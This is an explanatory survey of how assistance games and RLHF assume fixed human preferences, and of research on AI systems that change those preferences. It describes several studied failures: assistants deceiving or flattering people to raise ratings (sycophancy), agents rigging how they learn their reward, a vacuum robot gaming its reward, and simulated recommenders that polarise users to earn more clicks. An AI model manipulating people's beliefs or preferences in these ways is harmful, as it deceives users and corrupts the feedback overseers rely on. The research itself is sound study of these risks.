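# Influenceable human preferences as a gap in assistance games and reinforcement learning from human feedback

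## How assistance games and RLHF come to assume fixed preferences

Influenceable preferences are preferences that an AI system's own actions can change. They are a problem for two approaches to alignment, the effort to get AI systems to act as people want. The assistance game is a two-player model in which a person and a machine share a goal that only the person knows. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a system to produce the outputs that people favour when they compare or rate them. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, describe it as arguably the most common approach to alignment. Both approaches assume that a person's preferences exist before the system starts learning them and stay fixed while it does. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, object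 that people's preferences change over time, and that the systems built to serve those preferences can change them.

### Rewards, policies and horizons

Both approaches rest on the Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of acting over time. For example, an MDP can describe a software assistant that arranges a household's dinners. The state is the situation at a given moment, such as what the fridge contains and which day it is. The actions are what the assistant can do, such as ordering a takeaway or buying ingredients for a stew. A transition function gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and the action. A reward function, R(s, a, s′), assigns a number to each step from state s to state s′ by action a. In this example, the number represents how good the household finds that evening's dinner.

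A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state. The aim is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward:

E[ R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + R(s₁, a₁, s₂) + … + R(s_{H−1}, a_{H−1}, s_H) ]

H is the horizon, the number of future steps that count. Suppose a takeaway scores 5 every night, while a big stew scores 3 on the first night, because it is served late, and 7 on each of two nights of leftovers. Over a horizon of one night, the takeaway wins 5 to 3. Over three nights, the stew wins 17 to 15. The household's tastes are the same in both cases. The longer horizon only allows the assistant to accept a lower score now for higher scores later.

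The definition contains one reward function, R, which is the same every evening. A modeller can write some changes into the state, such as boredom after four nights of stew, but someone still has to choose a single rule for scoring every course of events, including those in which the household's tastes change. Carroll and colleagues give a case in which this is hard, because an MDP needs one reward function and the person supplies two. Alice, who has health problems, asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request she makes for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to disregard that request and help her order fast food.

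### A machine that does not know the goal

Hand-written reward functions have long caused problems. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) begins with the mathematician Norbert Wiener's 1960 warning that we had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". The paper gives the example of a vacuum robot rewarded for cleaning up dirt, which earns the most reward by repeatedly dumping the dirt on the floor and cleaning it up again.

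The computer scientist Stuart Russell, a co-author of the 2016 paper, had worked earlier on inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's reward function from their behaviour. The paper identifies two problems with using that method alone. First, a robot that adopted the inferred function as its own would learn from our morning routine to want coffee for itself, when we would like it to want us to have coffee. Second, the method assumes that the person acts efficiently, as if nobody were watching, and someone making coffee efficiently would not stop to show the robot where the spare beans are. The paper instead proposes a machine that has the fixed aim of maximising the human's reward but is uncertain what that reward is. This gives the machine a reason to learn about the reward and the person a reason to teach it.

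They called the resulting model a cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) game; "assistance game" is the name that later became common. It has two players, a human H and a robot R. It has a set of world states, a set of actions for each player, and a transition function T(s′ | s, a_H, a_R) that gives the chance of the next state. It also has a set Θ of what the definition calls "static reward parameters", which only the human observes, and a reward function

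R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)

in which s is the state, a_H and a_R are the two players' actions, and θ, one member of Θ, stands for what this particular human wants. The authors write θ after a semicolon to set it apart from the state, which changes. The last ingredients are a probability distribution over starting states and values of θ, which both players know, and a discount factor that can give later rewards less weight.

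The game starts with a randomly drawn state and θ. Only the human sees θ. At each step, the human and the robot both see the current state, act, and receive the same reward, and the transition function then produces a new state but never a new θ. If the robot's actions changed the human's preferences, the model would have no variable to record the change.

The paper's toy example shows what the robot learns. A human and a robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to the human, where θ is between 0 and 1, and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The human first makes two items in any mix, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ = 0.49, a slight preference for staples. If only her own items counted, the human would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1.00. But a robot that sees two staples will infer a strong preference and make 90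 staples, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. She gives up 0.02 on her own items to gain about 4 on the robot's, and the robot ends up with a better estimate of θ. In this game, information passes only from the human's fixed preference to the robot's belief about it.

The fixed θ also makes the game easier to solve. Games in which two players hold private information are very hard to solve in general. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a CIRL game reduces to a much easier problem with a single decision-maker, because the human's only private information is θ, which she observes once at the start. The robot can therefore act optimally by tracking only the current state and its own belief about θ. If θ drifted and only the human could see it drift, she would gain new private information at every step, and the proof would not apply without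 changes. So the theory's main results depend on this simplification. The paper's closing hope for machines that "provably converge to the right purpose as they go along" also requires a purpose that stays fixed long enough for them to converge on it.

### From comparisons to a reward model

RLHF also addresses goals that nobody can write down, but it requires less of the person than assistance games do. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) brought the method to modern neural networks. It describes its set-up as a special case of CIRL in which the human's only action is to state preferences.

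1. The system produces several outputs: clips of a simulated robot moving, say, or several answers to the same question.
2. A person looks at them and marks which one is better.
3. Developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict those choices.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the system so that its outputs score highly with the reward model.

The third step needs a bridge from choices to numbers, and the usual one is a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Let r(A) be the score of output A. The probability that a person prefers A to B is then

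P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))]

The probability depends only on the difference between the scores. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts who will win. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people actually made as likely as possible.

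In the 2017 experiments, contractors compared pairs of clips one or two seconds long, typically taking three to five seconds per pair. About an hour of these judgements was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to the language model GPT-3 and named the result InstructGPT. About 40 contractors first wrote examples of good answers, on which the model trained directly, and then ranked between four and nine model answers to each prompt. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons. The reward model gave each answer to a prompt a single score, and reinforcement learning trained the language model to score higher, with a penalty for straying too far from the model trained on the written examples. The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's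 answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time.

### Where the single reward function comes in

Christiano and colleagues evaluate their algorithm by supposing that a reward function r generates the human's preferences, meaning that the human prefers whichever clip has the higher total reward under r. The network's estimate of r changes during training, so they chose learning algorithms that cope well with such changes. The estimate changes because it is improving, while r itself stays fixed. Every comparison collected so far goes into one dataset as evidence about r.

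The Bradley-Terry model can accommodate a noisy or unreliable respondent, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out, but it can represent a change in preference only as noise. Suppose a household always prefers stew to curry in March and curry to stew in May, and the dataset holds equal numbers of both answers. The best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores are equal, so the reward model predicts an even split, which describes neither month. Inconsistent answers can therefore reflect either noise or a real change. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), whose title refers to this ambiguity, criticises the practice of treating moral judgements from one session as stable targets for AI systems.

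How much the assumption of fixed preferences matters depends on the task. People's idea of a backflip doesn't change during an hour of watching clips, so a fixed r is a good approximation there. InstructGPT's training was also narrow. Each episode consisted of one prompt, one answer and one score, so the model could not earn reward in a later turn for having changed someone with an earlier answer. Developers can also keep the estimate current by collecting new comparisons on their latest model and fitting a new reward model, as Ouyang and colleagues do. This does not show whether people's answers changed on their own or because of what earlier versions of the system had shown them.

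The approximation gets worse as the contact gets longer. Tomašev and colleagues observe that AI assistants increasingly remember past conversations and continually adapt their model of the user, and that such assistants may also shape their users' opinions. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, collect several decades of research in psychology and economics against the idea that preferences are a stored list that choices merely reveal. One finding bears directly on the comparison data used to train reward models, because people produce that data by choosing between options. After choosing between two options, people often come to value the chosen one more and the rejected one less, mostly when their initial preference was weak.

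### Wants, beliefs and ratings

Talk of "changing preferences" conflates wants, beliefs and ratings, which a system can alter separately. Suppose the dinner assistant's reward is the mark out of ten that the household gives each meal. Frozen pizza is easy to arrange, so high marks for it would serve the assistant's objective. The assistant could serve pizza so often that the household acquires a taste for it, which changes what they want. It could falsely tell them that this brand is as healthy as home cooking. They would want healthy food as much as before, but their new belief would make pizza seem to deserve a good mark. Or it could ask for the mark when everyone is hungriest and the box has just opened, which would raise the rating without changing their wants or beliefs.

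Each time, the reward data show the same high mark for pizza. Carroll and colleagues argue that existing reward-learning techniques conflate preferences with beliefs, moods and passing appetites, because all of these affect the feedback a person gives. A technique that assumes people act sensibly on full information may infer that a weak chess player is trying to lose. They therefore use θ for the person's whole cognitive state, including beliefs and emotions, in their own model, the Dynamic Reward MDP, which lets the reward function change as the system acts. In the assistance game, θ is only a fixed preference. Carroll and colleagues concede that it seems strange to say that someone's reward function has changed when only a belief has changed, and they doubt that anyone can fully separate the components of a person's cognitive state in practice.

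People's ratings can differ from what they want even when no system is trying to influence them. Kanwal and Tran cite experiments by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky in which people viewed a medical treatment more favourably when told its survival rate than when told its mortality rate, though the odds were identical. People also express different preferences depending on whether they choose between options, rate them or put a price on them. RLHF adds a further gap because the rater is often not the user. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their contractors had to guess what a user meant from the prompt alone. The researchers also stopped asking contractors whether an answer was potentially harmful, because judging this took too much speculation about how people would use it. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) traces the difficulty to RLHF's premise that people can immediately give stable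 judgements of an output, although the consequences of advice may take weeks to appear.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. One can check a belief against the facts, and one can collect a rating later or from someone else. There is no such external test for a changed want, and some changes are welcome, such as a child learning to like vegetables. The distinction also shows that the problem isn't limited to systems that change people's characters over months. Even before a user rates it, a single answer can give them a false belief or flatter them into a higher rating. This is one way training can reward sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy.

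Assistance games and RLHF both have a machine estimate a person's preferences and act on the estimate, and both assume that the machine's actions don't change those preferences. The question is what the machine will do, and what will happen to the person, when its actions do change them.

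## What an assistance game infers when the assistant has changed the person

If a person's preference θ really is fixed, an assistance game gives the machine no reason to tamper with it, because the reward depends on the true θ and no action can change that. The machine also gains nothing from a false belief about θ, which would only lead it to choose worse actions. And if it reasons correctly, it can't plan to push its own belief in a chosen direction.

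An assistant makes hot drinks for a woman who prefers either coffee or tea. It starts with a probability of 0.5 that she prefers coffee, and it knows that she picks her preferred drink 90% of the time. If she picks coffee, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, raises the 0.5 to 0.9. If she picks tea, the probability falls to 0.1. Before she picks, the two outcomes are equally likely, so the average of the beliefs the assistant might soon hold is 0.5, exactly where it began. The same is true from any starting probability p. The chance that she picks coffee is 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p), and the belief that follows is 0.9p divided by that chance. Multiplying the two leaves 0.9p. The same sum for tea leaves 0.1p, and together they make

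0.9p + 0.1p = p

The assistant can ask a more revealing question, which will move its belief further, but it cannot expect the answer to move that belief towards coffee. If it hides the tea, the person will take coffee whichever drink she prefers, so an assistant that remembers hiding the tea learns nothing from her choice.

This guarantee is narrower than it may seem. In the game Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define, both players see the whole state of the world, so the human has no false beliefs about it for the robot to exploit. The model therefore doesn't cover an assistant that could falsely tell her that coffee is good for her heart.

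### The coffee drinker who used to drink tea

Now let the preference change. The woman arrives as a tea drinker, and the assistant serves her almost nothing but coffee for a month, which turns her into a coffee drinker. Only then does it start to record her choices. She picks coffee three times in a row. If she had always preferred coffee, the chance of this would be 0.9³ = 0.729. If she had always preferred tea, it would be 0.1³ = 0.001. The two starting probabilities are equal and cancel, so the probability that she has always preferred coffee is

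0.729 / (0.729 + 0.001) = 0.729 / 0.730 ≈ 99.9%

She preferred tea a month ago. The assistant has applied Bayes' rule correctly, but its model has only two hypotheses, that she has always preferred coffee or that she has always preferred tea, and both are false. The error doesn't depend on an unlikely run of choices, because someone who has switched from tea to coffee picks coffee three times in a row 73% of the time. More data makes the error worse, and after ten coffees the odds in favour of a lifelong taste for coffee are about 3.5 billion to one.

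Earlier records would be of limited help, because under the fixed-preference model the odds depend only on how many more coffees than teas she has chosen, not on the order of her choices. If she chose tea three times before the month of coffee and coffee three times after it, the assistant's belief returns to 50%, the same as for someone who alternates at random. Three more coffees raise it to 99.9% again.

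This can be fixed by adding a third hypothesis, that she preferred tea until the assistant intervened and has preferred coffee since. Suppose this hypothesis starts with a probability of 0.1 and the other two with 0.45 each. If she then chooses coffee three times and there is no earlier record, the probability that she changed is only 18%, because she would make the same choices now if she had always preferred coffee. If the record also shows three earlier choices of tea, the probability is about 99%. An assistant can therefore detect its own influence if it has a record of her choices before it intervened and a model that allows preferences to change, but this doesn't settle which drink it should serve.

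Whether the assistant would convert her on purpose depends on how it chooses its actions. One that plans with the fixed-preference model has no reason to try, because its model assumes preferences cannot change. It changes her by accident, then treats her new preference as confirmation of its estimate. An assistant trained by trial and error can learn to convert people without modelling preference change. If it makes good coffee and poor tea, and people served coffee for a month give higher scores afterwards, training will reinforce the month of coffee. An assistant that models the change correctly and is instructed to satisfy whatever preference she ends up with could plan the same thing deliberately.

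### Riggable and uninfluenceable learning

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) generalises this last problem. It studies an agent that learns its reward function while pursuing it, which turns people's feedback into something the agent can optimise. In its running example, a child chooses a career by asking a parent. The parent the child asks determines whether the child's reward function is "become a banker", which is easy to satisfy and gives a reward of 10, or "become a doctor", which gives a reward of 1.

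A learning process, ρ, takes the complete record h of the agent's actions and observations and returns a probability for each possible reward function R. Since the record depends on what the agent does, the reward function may too. The process is uninfluenceable if one can write it as

P(R | h, ρ) = Σ_μ P(R | η, μ) P(μ | h, ξ)

Here μ is a possible environment, ξ is the agent's starting distribution over environments, and η gives the probability that each reward function is the right one in each environment. The environment alone determines what the agent should want, and the record only provides evidence about which environment the agent is in. The static θ of an assistance game fits this definition because it is a fact about the world that the robot learns.

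Being unriggable is a weaker condition. It requires that the final reward function, averaged over everything that might happen, be the same whatever policy the agent follows. The drinks assistant met this condition when its average future belief stayed at p. A process that fails it is riggable, which means the agent can push the average towards a reward function that is easier to satisfy.

The child's case can be any of these. If the parents always agree, asking either one reveals a fact, and the process is uninfluenceable. If the mother will certainly answer "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose the career by choosing which parent to ask, and the process is riggable. If all four combinations of answers are equally likely, asking either parent gives each career a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable. It is still influenceable, because when the parents disagree,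 no fact determines which answer is right.

A riggable process can make an agent accept a loss that no reward function justifies. Suppose asking the mother reduces the reward by 1 whichever career the child ends up with. The child still asks her and gets 9, because asking the father would lead to the doctor's reward of 1. Yet asking her is worse under both careers' reward functions. Armstrong and colleagues prove more generally that a process is riggable exactly when some relabelling of its reward functions would lead the best-scoring policy to a certain loss on all of them.

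They also trained agents on a small grid with money to the north, a stethoscope to the south, the father one square to the west and the mother two squares to the east. Each step reduced the reward by 0.1. An ordinary agent took its reward function from the first parent it reached and, if it asked nobody, stayed undecided between the two. A "counterfactual" agent used the answer the mother would have given if it had gone straight to her. The scores below all treat the mother's answer as correct.

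| What the parents will answer | Kind of learning | What the ordinary agent learned to do | Its score | Counterfactual agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Riggable | Walk to the mother for an answer it could already predict, then take the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Riggable | Ask nobody and take the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Unriggable but influenceable | Ask the father, who is nearer, and act on his answer | 2.45 | 5.0 |
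| Always the same as each other, "banker" or "doctor" equally likely | Uninfluenceable | Ask the father and act on his answer | 5.2 | 5.2 |

The second row is the most troubling. The ordinary agent scored 4.9 by its own measure because it stayed undecided and counted half of the banker's reward. It could predict the answer it would get by asking, and it scored higher by that measure if it never asked.

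These tiny worlds were built to display the failure, so we can't tell from the numbers how often real systems would behave this way. The parents in them also never change their minds, and the agent rigs the outcome only by choosing whom to ask, or whether to ask. But the drinks assistant's learning process is still riggable under the definition if the assistant is told to serve whatever the woman prefers at the end of the month and can change that preference.

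Armstrong and colleagues propose the remedy their counterfactual agent used, and they explain it with an envelope. An agent told to maximise the reward function that someone wrote in an envelope an hour ago cannot influence it. If the instruction refers to what the envelope will contain in an hour, the agent can write the message itself. If it refers to what the envelope would have contained had nobody switched the agent on, the agent gains nothing by forging a message. Under this remedy, the drinks assistant would serve the woman tea, which she would have preferred had the assistant never arrived, even though she now asks for coffee. The assistant would also have to estimate that counterfactual preference. Armstrong and colleagues concede that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so designers would have to settle a great deal in advance.

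Being unriggable is not enough. In the paper's chess example, a coin toss decides whether the agent plays white or black, and the agent is rewarded if its side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the two reward functions without swapping sides, so that it is rewarded if the other side wins. Whether or not it swaps, it has a one-half chance of ending up with the reward function for a white win, so the process is unriggable. The agent still swaps, because losing a chess game deliberately is much easier than winning one.

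Even an uninfluenceable learning process only prevents the assistant from biasing its estimate of the reward, and the assistant can still benefit from changing the person's preferences. If a dinner assistant is certain from the start that the right reward is the household's rating of its dinner, it has no estimate to bias, but it can still earn more reward by getting the household to like frozen pizza.

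### Preferences that vary but do not respond

A decade after the original paper, the theory of assistance games has begun to relax the assumption that θ is fixed. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026), coauthored by Russell, allows a different preference in every round. In each of T rounds, the human sees that round's preference and acts. The assistant sees only the action and responds, and both receive the same reward, between 0 and 1.

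The paper measures success by regret, the gap between what the human and assistant earned together and a benchmark computed in hindsight. The benchmark is 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned on the same preferences. The paper gives efficient algorithms for a human and an assistant who learn separately. Their regret over T rounds grows roughly as T^(3/4), so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. If the two agree beforehand on a code for announcing changes of policy, regret grows only as about √T. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction than 1 − 1/e unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false.

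All of this requires that "nature", the theorist's name for whatever sets the preferences, fix the entire sequence of preferences before the first round. The model therefore fits someone who drinks coffee on weekdays and tea on Sundays, but not someone who came to prefer coffee because the assistant kept serving it.

An appendix proves what goes wrong without this condition, when nature may choose each preference after seeing how the earlier rounds went. The proof uses a game in which the assistant scores 1 for naming the human's current preference and 0 otherwise, and the human's action serves only as a signal. There are N possible preferences, at least three, and N − 1 signals. The human and the assistant choose independently, given the history, so in every round there is some preference that they would convey correctly at most half the time, and nature picks that one. In hindsight, a pair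 that ignored the rarest preference would have been right in at least (N − 1)/N of the rounds. Regret is therefore at least

(N − 1)/N × T − T/2 = (N − 2)/(2N) × T

With three drinks and two signals, this is a sixth of all rounds, however long the game lasts. For any number of signals M greater than one and smaller than N, the corresponding bound is (M − 1)/(2M + 2) × T.

This bound describes the worst case in some games. It also measures regret against the full score of the best pair, whereas the algorithms are guaranteed only 63% of that score. With three preferences, 63% of two thirds is about 0.42 per round, less than the one half that the proof allows the players, so the bound alone does not rule out the weaker guarantee. By the same arithmetic, it does rule it out with five or more preferences.

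The adaptive case also doesn't model an assistant that changes people, because nature in the proof is an opponent that picks whichever preference the pair will handle worst. A tea drinker who drifts towards the coffee she is served is much more predictable, and an assistant might serve her new taste very well. Regret, the measure of success, would then not detect the assistant's influence, because it compares the pair with other policies on the same sequence of preferences, although a different assistant would have produced a different sequence. After a year of coffee, the best policy in hindsight is to have served coffee, and regret does not account for the tea she would otherwise have wanted.

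### The rival reading: a fixed preference that people discover

One may object that the woman's preferences never changed, and that she may always have preferred coffee but had not drunk enough of it to know. If so, the month of coffee taught her what she liked, and the 99.9% is correct. Several researchers have built models on this idea, in which the reward function stays fixed and the person gets better at pursuing it.

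Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, simulated people who start out ignorant and revise their estimate of each action's value as rewards come in. An observer then tried to infer their true reward function, choosing among 25 candidates on a five-by-five grid, each with a starting probability of 4%. When the observer wrongly assumed a learner's behaviour was already settled, it gave the true function a probability barely above 4% even after 181 recorded attempts. When the observer knew the person was learning but had some details of the learning rule wrong, it usually did much better, often reaching 20% or more.

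A learner can even reveal more about their preferences than an expert does. In another of their examples, each of two actions yields an apple or a banana, and in the extreme case the outcome is pure chance. An expert's choice then reveals nothing about which fruit they prefer, because both actions are equally good. A learner who gets an apple and repeats the action shows a liking for apples, even though the action had no effect on which fruit came.

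*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) proves what an observer can infer about someone who is still learning what they like, such as a film recommender's user who is finding out which films they enjoy. If the observer knows only that the person's average shortfall against the best choice eventually goes to zero, predicting that their latest choice is their favourite works well, but no method can reliably learn how strongly they prefer it. To learn that, the observer must also assume that people pick options with probabilities that rise in a specific way with estimated reward, and that these estimates converge on the truth.

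An assistant can also influence a person's behaviour without changing their preference. Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games*, consider a helper who unlocks doors in a maze while a human heads for a target that the helper does not know. The human takes different routes depending on which doors are open, and the helper can locate the target faster by comparing those routes than by watching the human in a single maze.

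These models can account for much of what looks like preference change, including growing skill, first experiences of something new and the correction of mistakes. They leave out the case where the assistant has changed the person's preferences, because they all assume a true reward function that the assistant cannot alter. In the 2026 paper, the observer only watches, and the simulated learners get accurate feedback on how good each choice was, unlike a person whom the assistant has misled about her heart.

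Without a further test, any change in the woman's preferences can be interpreted as discovery. If one assistant turns her towards coffee and another would have turned her towards tea, either change could be described as revealing her real taste. The learning models supply a test, because a person who converges on a fixed reward function should reach the same preference by either route, given enough experience of both drinks. If her final preference still depends on which assistant she had, one fixed preference cannot explain both outcomes. Psychologists have found that choosing an option tends to make people value it more, which suggests that some final preferences do depend on the route, at least when the initial preference was weak.

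Russell, a co-author of both 2026 papers, suggests in his book *Human Compatible* (2019) that machines should learn people's preferences about the processes that change their preferences. Processes that people might endorse include travel, living among people who argue seriously about morality, and time alone to think. He calls these preference-neutral because people who enter into them don't expect their preferences to change in any particular direction, though he grants that some readers will dispute the label.

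The idea closely resembles unriggability, applied to the person's preferences instead of the machine's estimate. By this standard, the month of coffee is objectionable because anyone could have predicted which way it would change the person's preferences. But the standard also casts doubt on a wine-tasting course, since most people expect to like wine more afterward, and the chess example shows that a process can be neutral on average and still be open to exploitation. In his best-known warning on the subject, Russell argues that algorithms rewarded for clicks, which are already in wide use, do best by changing their users until their clicks are easier to predict, rather than by finding what they already like.

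## Recommender simulations that measure and limit preference shifting

Russell's warning about click-driven algorithms is hard to check on real people, because nobody can observe their preferences directly. In a simulation, researchers program the users' preferences and a rule for how those preferences respond to what a recommender shows, so they can measure the preferences at every step. Four papers published between 2020 and 2023 used such simulations to study when a recommender learns to exploit the rule, and three of them tested ways to prevent it.

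### An incentive that depends on the training method

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, start from a recommender that its developers judge by how accurately it predicts clicks. It can become more accurate by getting better at predicting its users or by changing them in the way Russell describes. They use "auto-induced distributional shift" to mean any change that an algorithm's behaviour causes in the data it later receives. Such a change can be welcome, as when a system that warns drivers of collisions alters its own data by preventing crashes.

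Krueger and colleagues call an incentive present when some behaviour would improve the score, and hidden when the learner would still adopt that behaviour no more often than chance, however long it trained. A recommender that learns only from the current click does not learn how today's article affects the reader next month, so its incentive to change the reader is present but hidden. Krueger and colleagues devised two tests to find out what reveals a hidden incentive to a learner. The tests are simple enough that any learner exposed to the incentive should follow it.

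In one test, the learner forecasts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best forecast for each is zero. But if its forecast for one of them exceeds 0.5, the other has no variance at the next step and becomes perfectly predictable. Forecasting just above 0.5 instead of 0 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error, but it lowers the total error if the variance it removes is larger than that. The learner fails the test if it makes the worse forecast to get the easier task.

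The other test is a game in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Cooperating costs the agent 0.5 now and earns it an extra 1 at the next step:

| | Agent defects now | Agent cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| It defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| It cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

The researchers set the agent to optimize only its current reward, so it should always defect. Cooperating corresponds to a recommender that gives up clicks today to turn the user into someone who will click more tomorrow.

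Ordinary learning algorithms passed both tests. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel, periodically replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth, and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. With large populations and frequent copying, learners often failed, even though the measure of success had not changed. One reason is that copying rewards performance over a longer period than each learner's own updates do, so learners whose actions happen to improve later performance survive.

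Learners also failed when copying took place at every step, which this explanation does not cover. Krueger and colleagues attribute these failures to a correlation between an agent's current and previous actions. An agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the previous step, so it is already receiving the benefit. A lone defector among cooperators scores 0.5 for one step and gets copied. On the next step it scores −0.5 and ranks last, because its earlier defection now lowers its score.

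The same correlation can mislead a Q-learning agent trained without a population. Q-learning estimates the value of each action from the rewards that have followed it. Because the agent usually repeats its last action, it mostly compares repeated defection, which earns −0.5, with repeated cooperation, which earns 0. In 10 of 30 runs it settled into cooperating most of the time, though the researchers had set it to ignore future rewards. This happened only when they started it in a cooperative state with a planted memory of an unrewarding defection; otherwise, it always learned to defect. A nominally short-sighted system can therefore still behave as if it planned ahead, so shortening its horizon, the obvious safeguard, may not stop it from changing users for later reward.

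Their remedy, context swapping, hides the incentive again. It trains several learners in as many copies of the environment and moves every learner to a different copy at each step, so the benefit of a learner's investment in one copy goes to whichever learner arrives next. This brought failures in both tests down to nearly the level of ordinary training, except in a small population with very frequent copying, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

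Krueger and colleagues then built a simulated news site with ten types of reader and ten types of article. Whenever the recommender shows a reader an article at the top of the page, readers of that type become slightly more interested in that type of article. This rule is based on the finding that people are more likely to believe a claim they have seen before. Readers who like the top article visit more often, and those who dislike it visit less often. Each recommender is a small neural network that predicts which article the current reader will click.

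In 20 trials, population-based training made the recommenders accurate sooner and changed readers' interests faster and further. Within a few hundred steps, the audience had typically collapsed to a single type of reader. The extra shifting appeared only in recommenders with an accuracy above 60%. Below that, population-based training caused less shifting than ordinary training, which suggests that a recommender must be fairly good before it can pick up the incentive to shift interests. Context swapping did not help. The copies of the readership drifted apart, so a recommender that moved to a new copy could meet readers its old predictions no longer suited.

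### Polarising users before pleasing them

The recommenders on that news site were simple predictors, whereas large platforms have begun to use reinforcement learning, which plans over a sequence of recommendations. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, define two ways in which such recommenders can involve user tampering. Tampering is learnable if the recommender has an instrumental goal to affect the user's hidden preferences, meaning that it can affect them and would raise its expected reward by doing so. A recommender exploits tampering if, in at least one situation, it recommends something other than what the same training would have taught it to recommend if recommendations did not affect later preferences. Learnable tampering does not imply exploitation, because a recommender may never learn to use the opportunity.

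A causal influence diagram can help show whether a system could learn to tamper with users' preferences. The diagram is a graph that links the system's decisions to its rewards through everything those decisions affect. If a path of arrows runs from a decision to a reward through some variable, the system may have an incentive to control that variable. For example, a recommender's choice of article affects the user's interests, which affect later clicks, which bring reward, so the recommender may have an incentive to shift those interests.

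Preferences affect clicks whether or not the platform's designers include them in the model, and a better record of behaviour would not remove this effect. Kasirzadeh and Evans imagine two students who have each clicked on the same three articles about student politics, one out of interest and the other because his friends are in the photographs. The platform holds identical records for both, but they will react differently to an article about federal politics.

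The diagram also shows why established remedies such as Armstrong's counterfactual agent do not transfer to click-driven recommenders. These remedies protect the learning of a reward function, but a click-driven recommender already has a fixed one, like the dinner assistant that was certain of its reward. The user is part of the environment in which the recommender earns reward, so Kasirzadeh and Evans describe user tampering as tampering with the transition function. They also consider scoring recommendations against a saved model of the user's original tastes. This might remove the incentive to tamper, but it would give poor recommendations to anyone who later became interested in politics for their own reasons.

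Their simulation gives each user three probabilities of clicking, one each for left-wing, centrist and right-wing articles. For a "strong left" user, these are 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1. When a partisan user receives an article from the opposing side, their probability of clicking on articles from their own side rises by a random factor, up to 0.75. The rule draws on studies of social media in which exposure to opposing views increased polarisation. Each session has 30 recommendations, and the recommender earns a point for each click.

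Simple arithmetic shows why polarising could pay. Thirty left-wing articles would bring the strong-left user to click 30 × 0.4 = 12 times on average. Suppose the recommender instead spends k recommendations on right-wing articles, and these raise the left-wing probability to the maximum. The expected number of clicks is then

0.1k + 0.75(30 − k)

This is more than 12 for any k up to 16. If each opposing article raised the probability by roughly 4%, 16 would be enough to reach the maximum.

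Kasirzadeh and Evans trained a Q-learning agent on five such users and then ran 10,000 test sessions with each. They chose basic Q-learning, which provably approaches the best policy, over the neural-network version that platforms use, because that version might have settled on a harmless policy by accident. With partisan users, the agent spent roughly the first quarter of the session identifying which side they were on. In the second quarter, it mostly recommended articles from the opposing side, which these users rarely clicked. It then recommended their own side's articles for most of the remaining half. The simulated centrist's tastes could not shift, and the agent gave him centrist articles. The pattern held for four users who were not in the training set.

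The two researchers infer exploitation from this pattern, but their own definition requires a stricter comparison with a second agent trained on users whose tastes never change. The centrist is close to such a control, since the agent stopped polarising where polarising had no effect.

A much cruder policy earned about as much reward. It recommended articles at random for the first ten steps, then stayed with whichever source had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans consider this a further cause for concern, because training repeatedly converged on the polarising policy even though a comparable alternative existed. The result might also suggest that a platform would lose little by giving up tampering, although the crude policy also polarises some users by chance, since about a third of its random articles come from the opposing side. Some of its later clicks come from those users.

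### Forecasting the shift and penalising it

Kasirzadeh and Evans sketch a recommender that combines several models but do not test it. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, had already tested a remedy that a platform could apply before releasing a new recommender. They argue that whoever chooses a recommender also chooses how to influence its users. Engagement, the usual measure of success, does not capture this influence, so a system that replaced all of a user's tastes would still score well if the user kept clicking.

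The platform first has to forecast the influence, using its existing logs of what users saw and chose. A neural network takes one user's history and estimates that user's current preferences. An assumed choice model then converts the preferences into a probability for each item on the next list, and training adjusts the network until those probabilities fit the actual choices. To test a new recommender without exposing real users to it, the platform has it generate a list, samples a choice from the predicted probabilities, adds both to the history and repeats.

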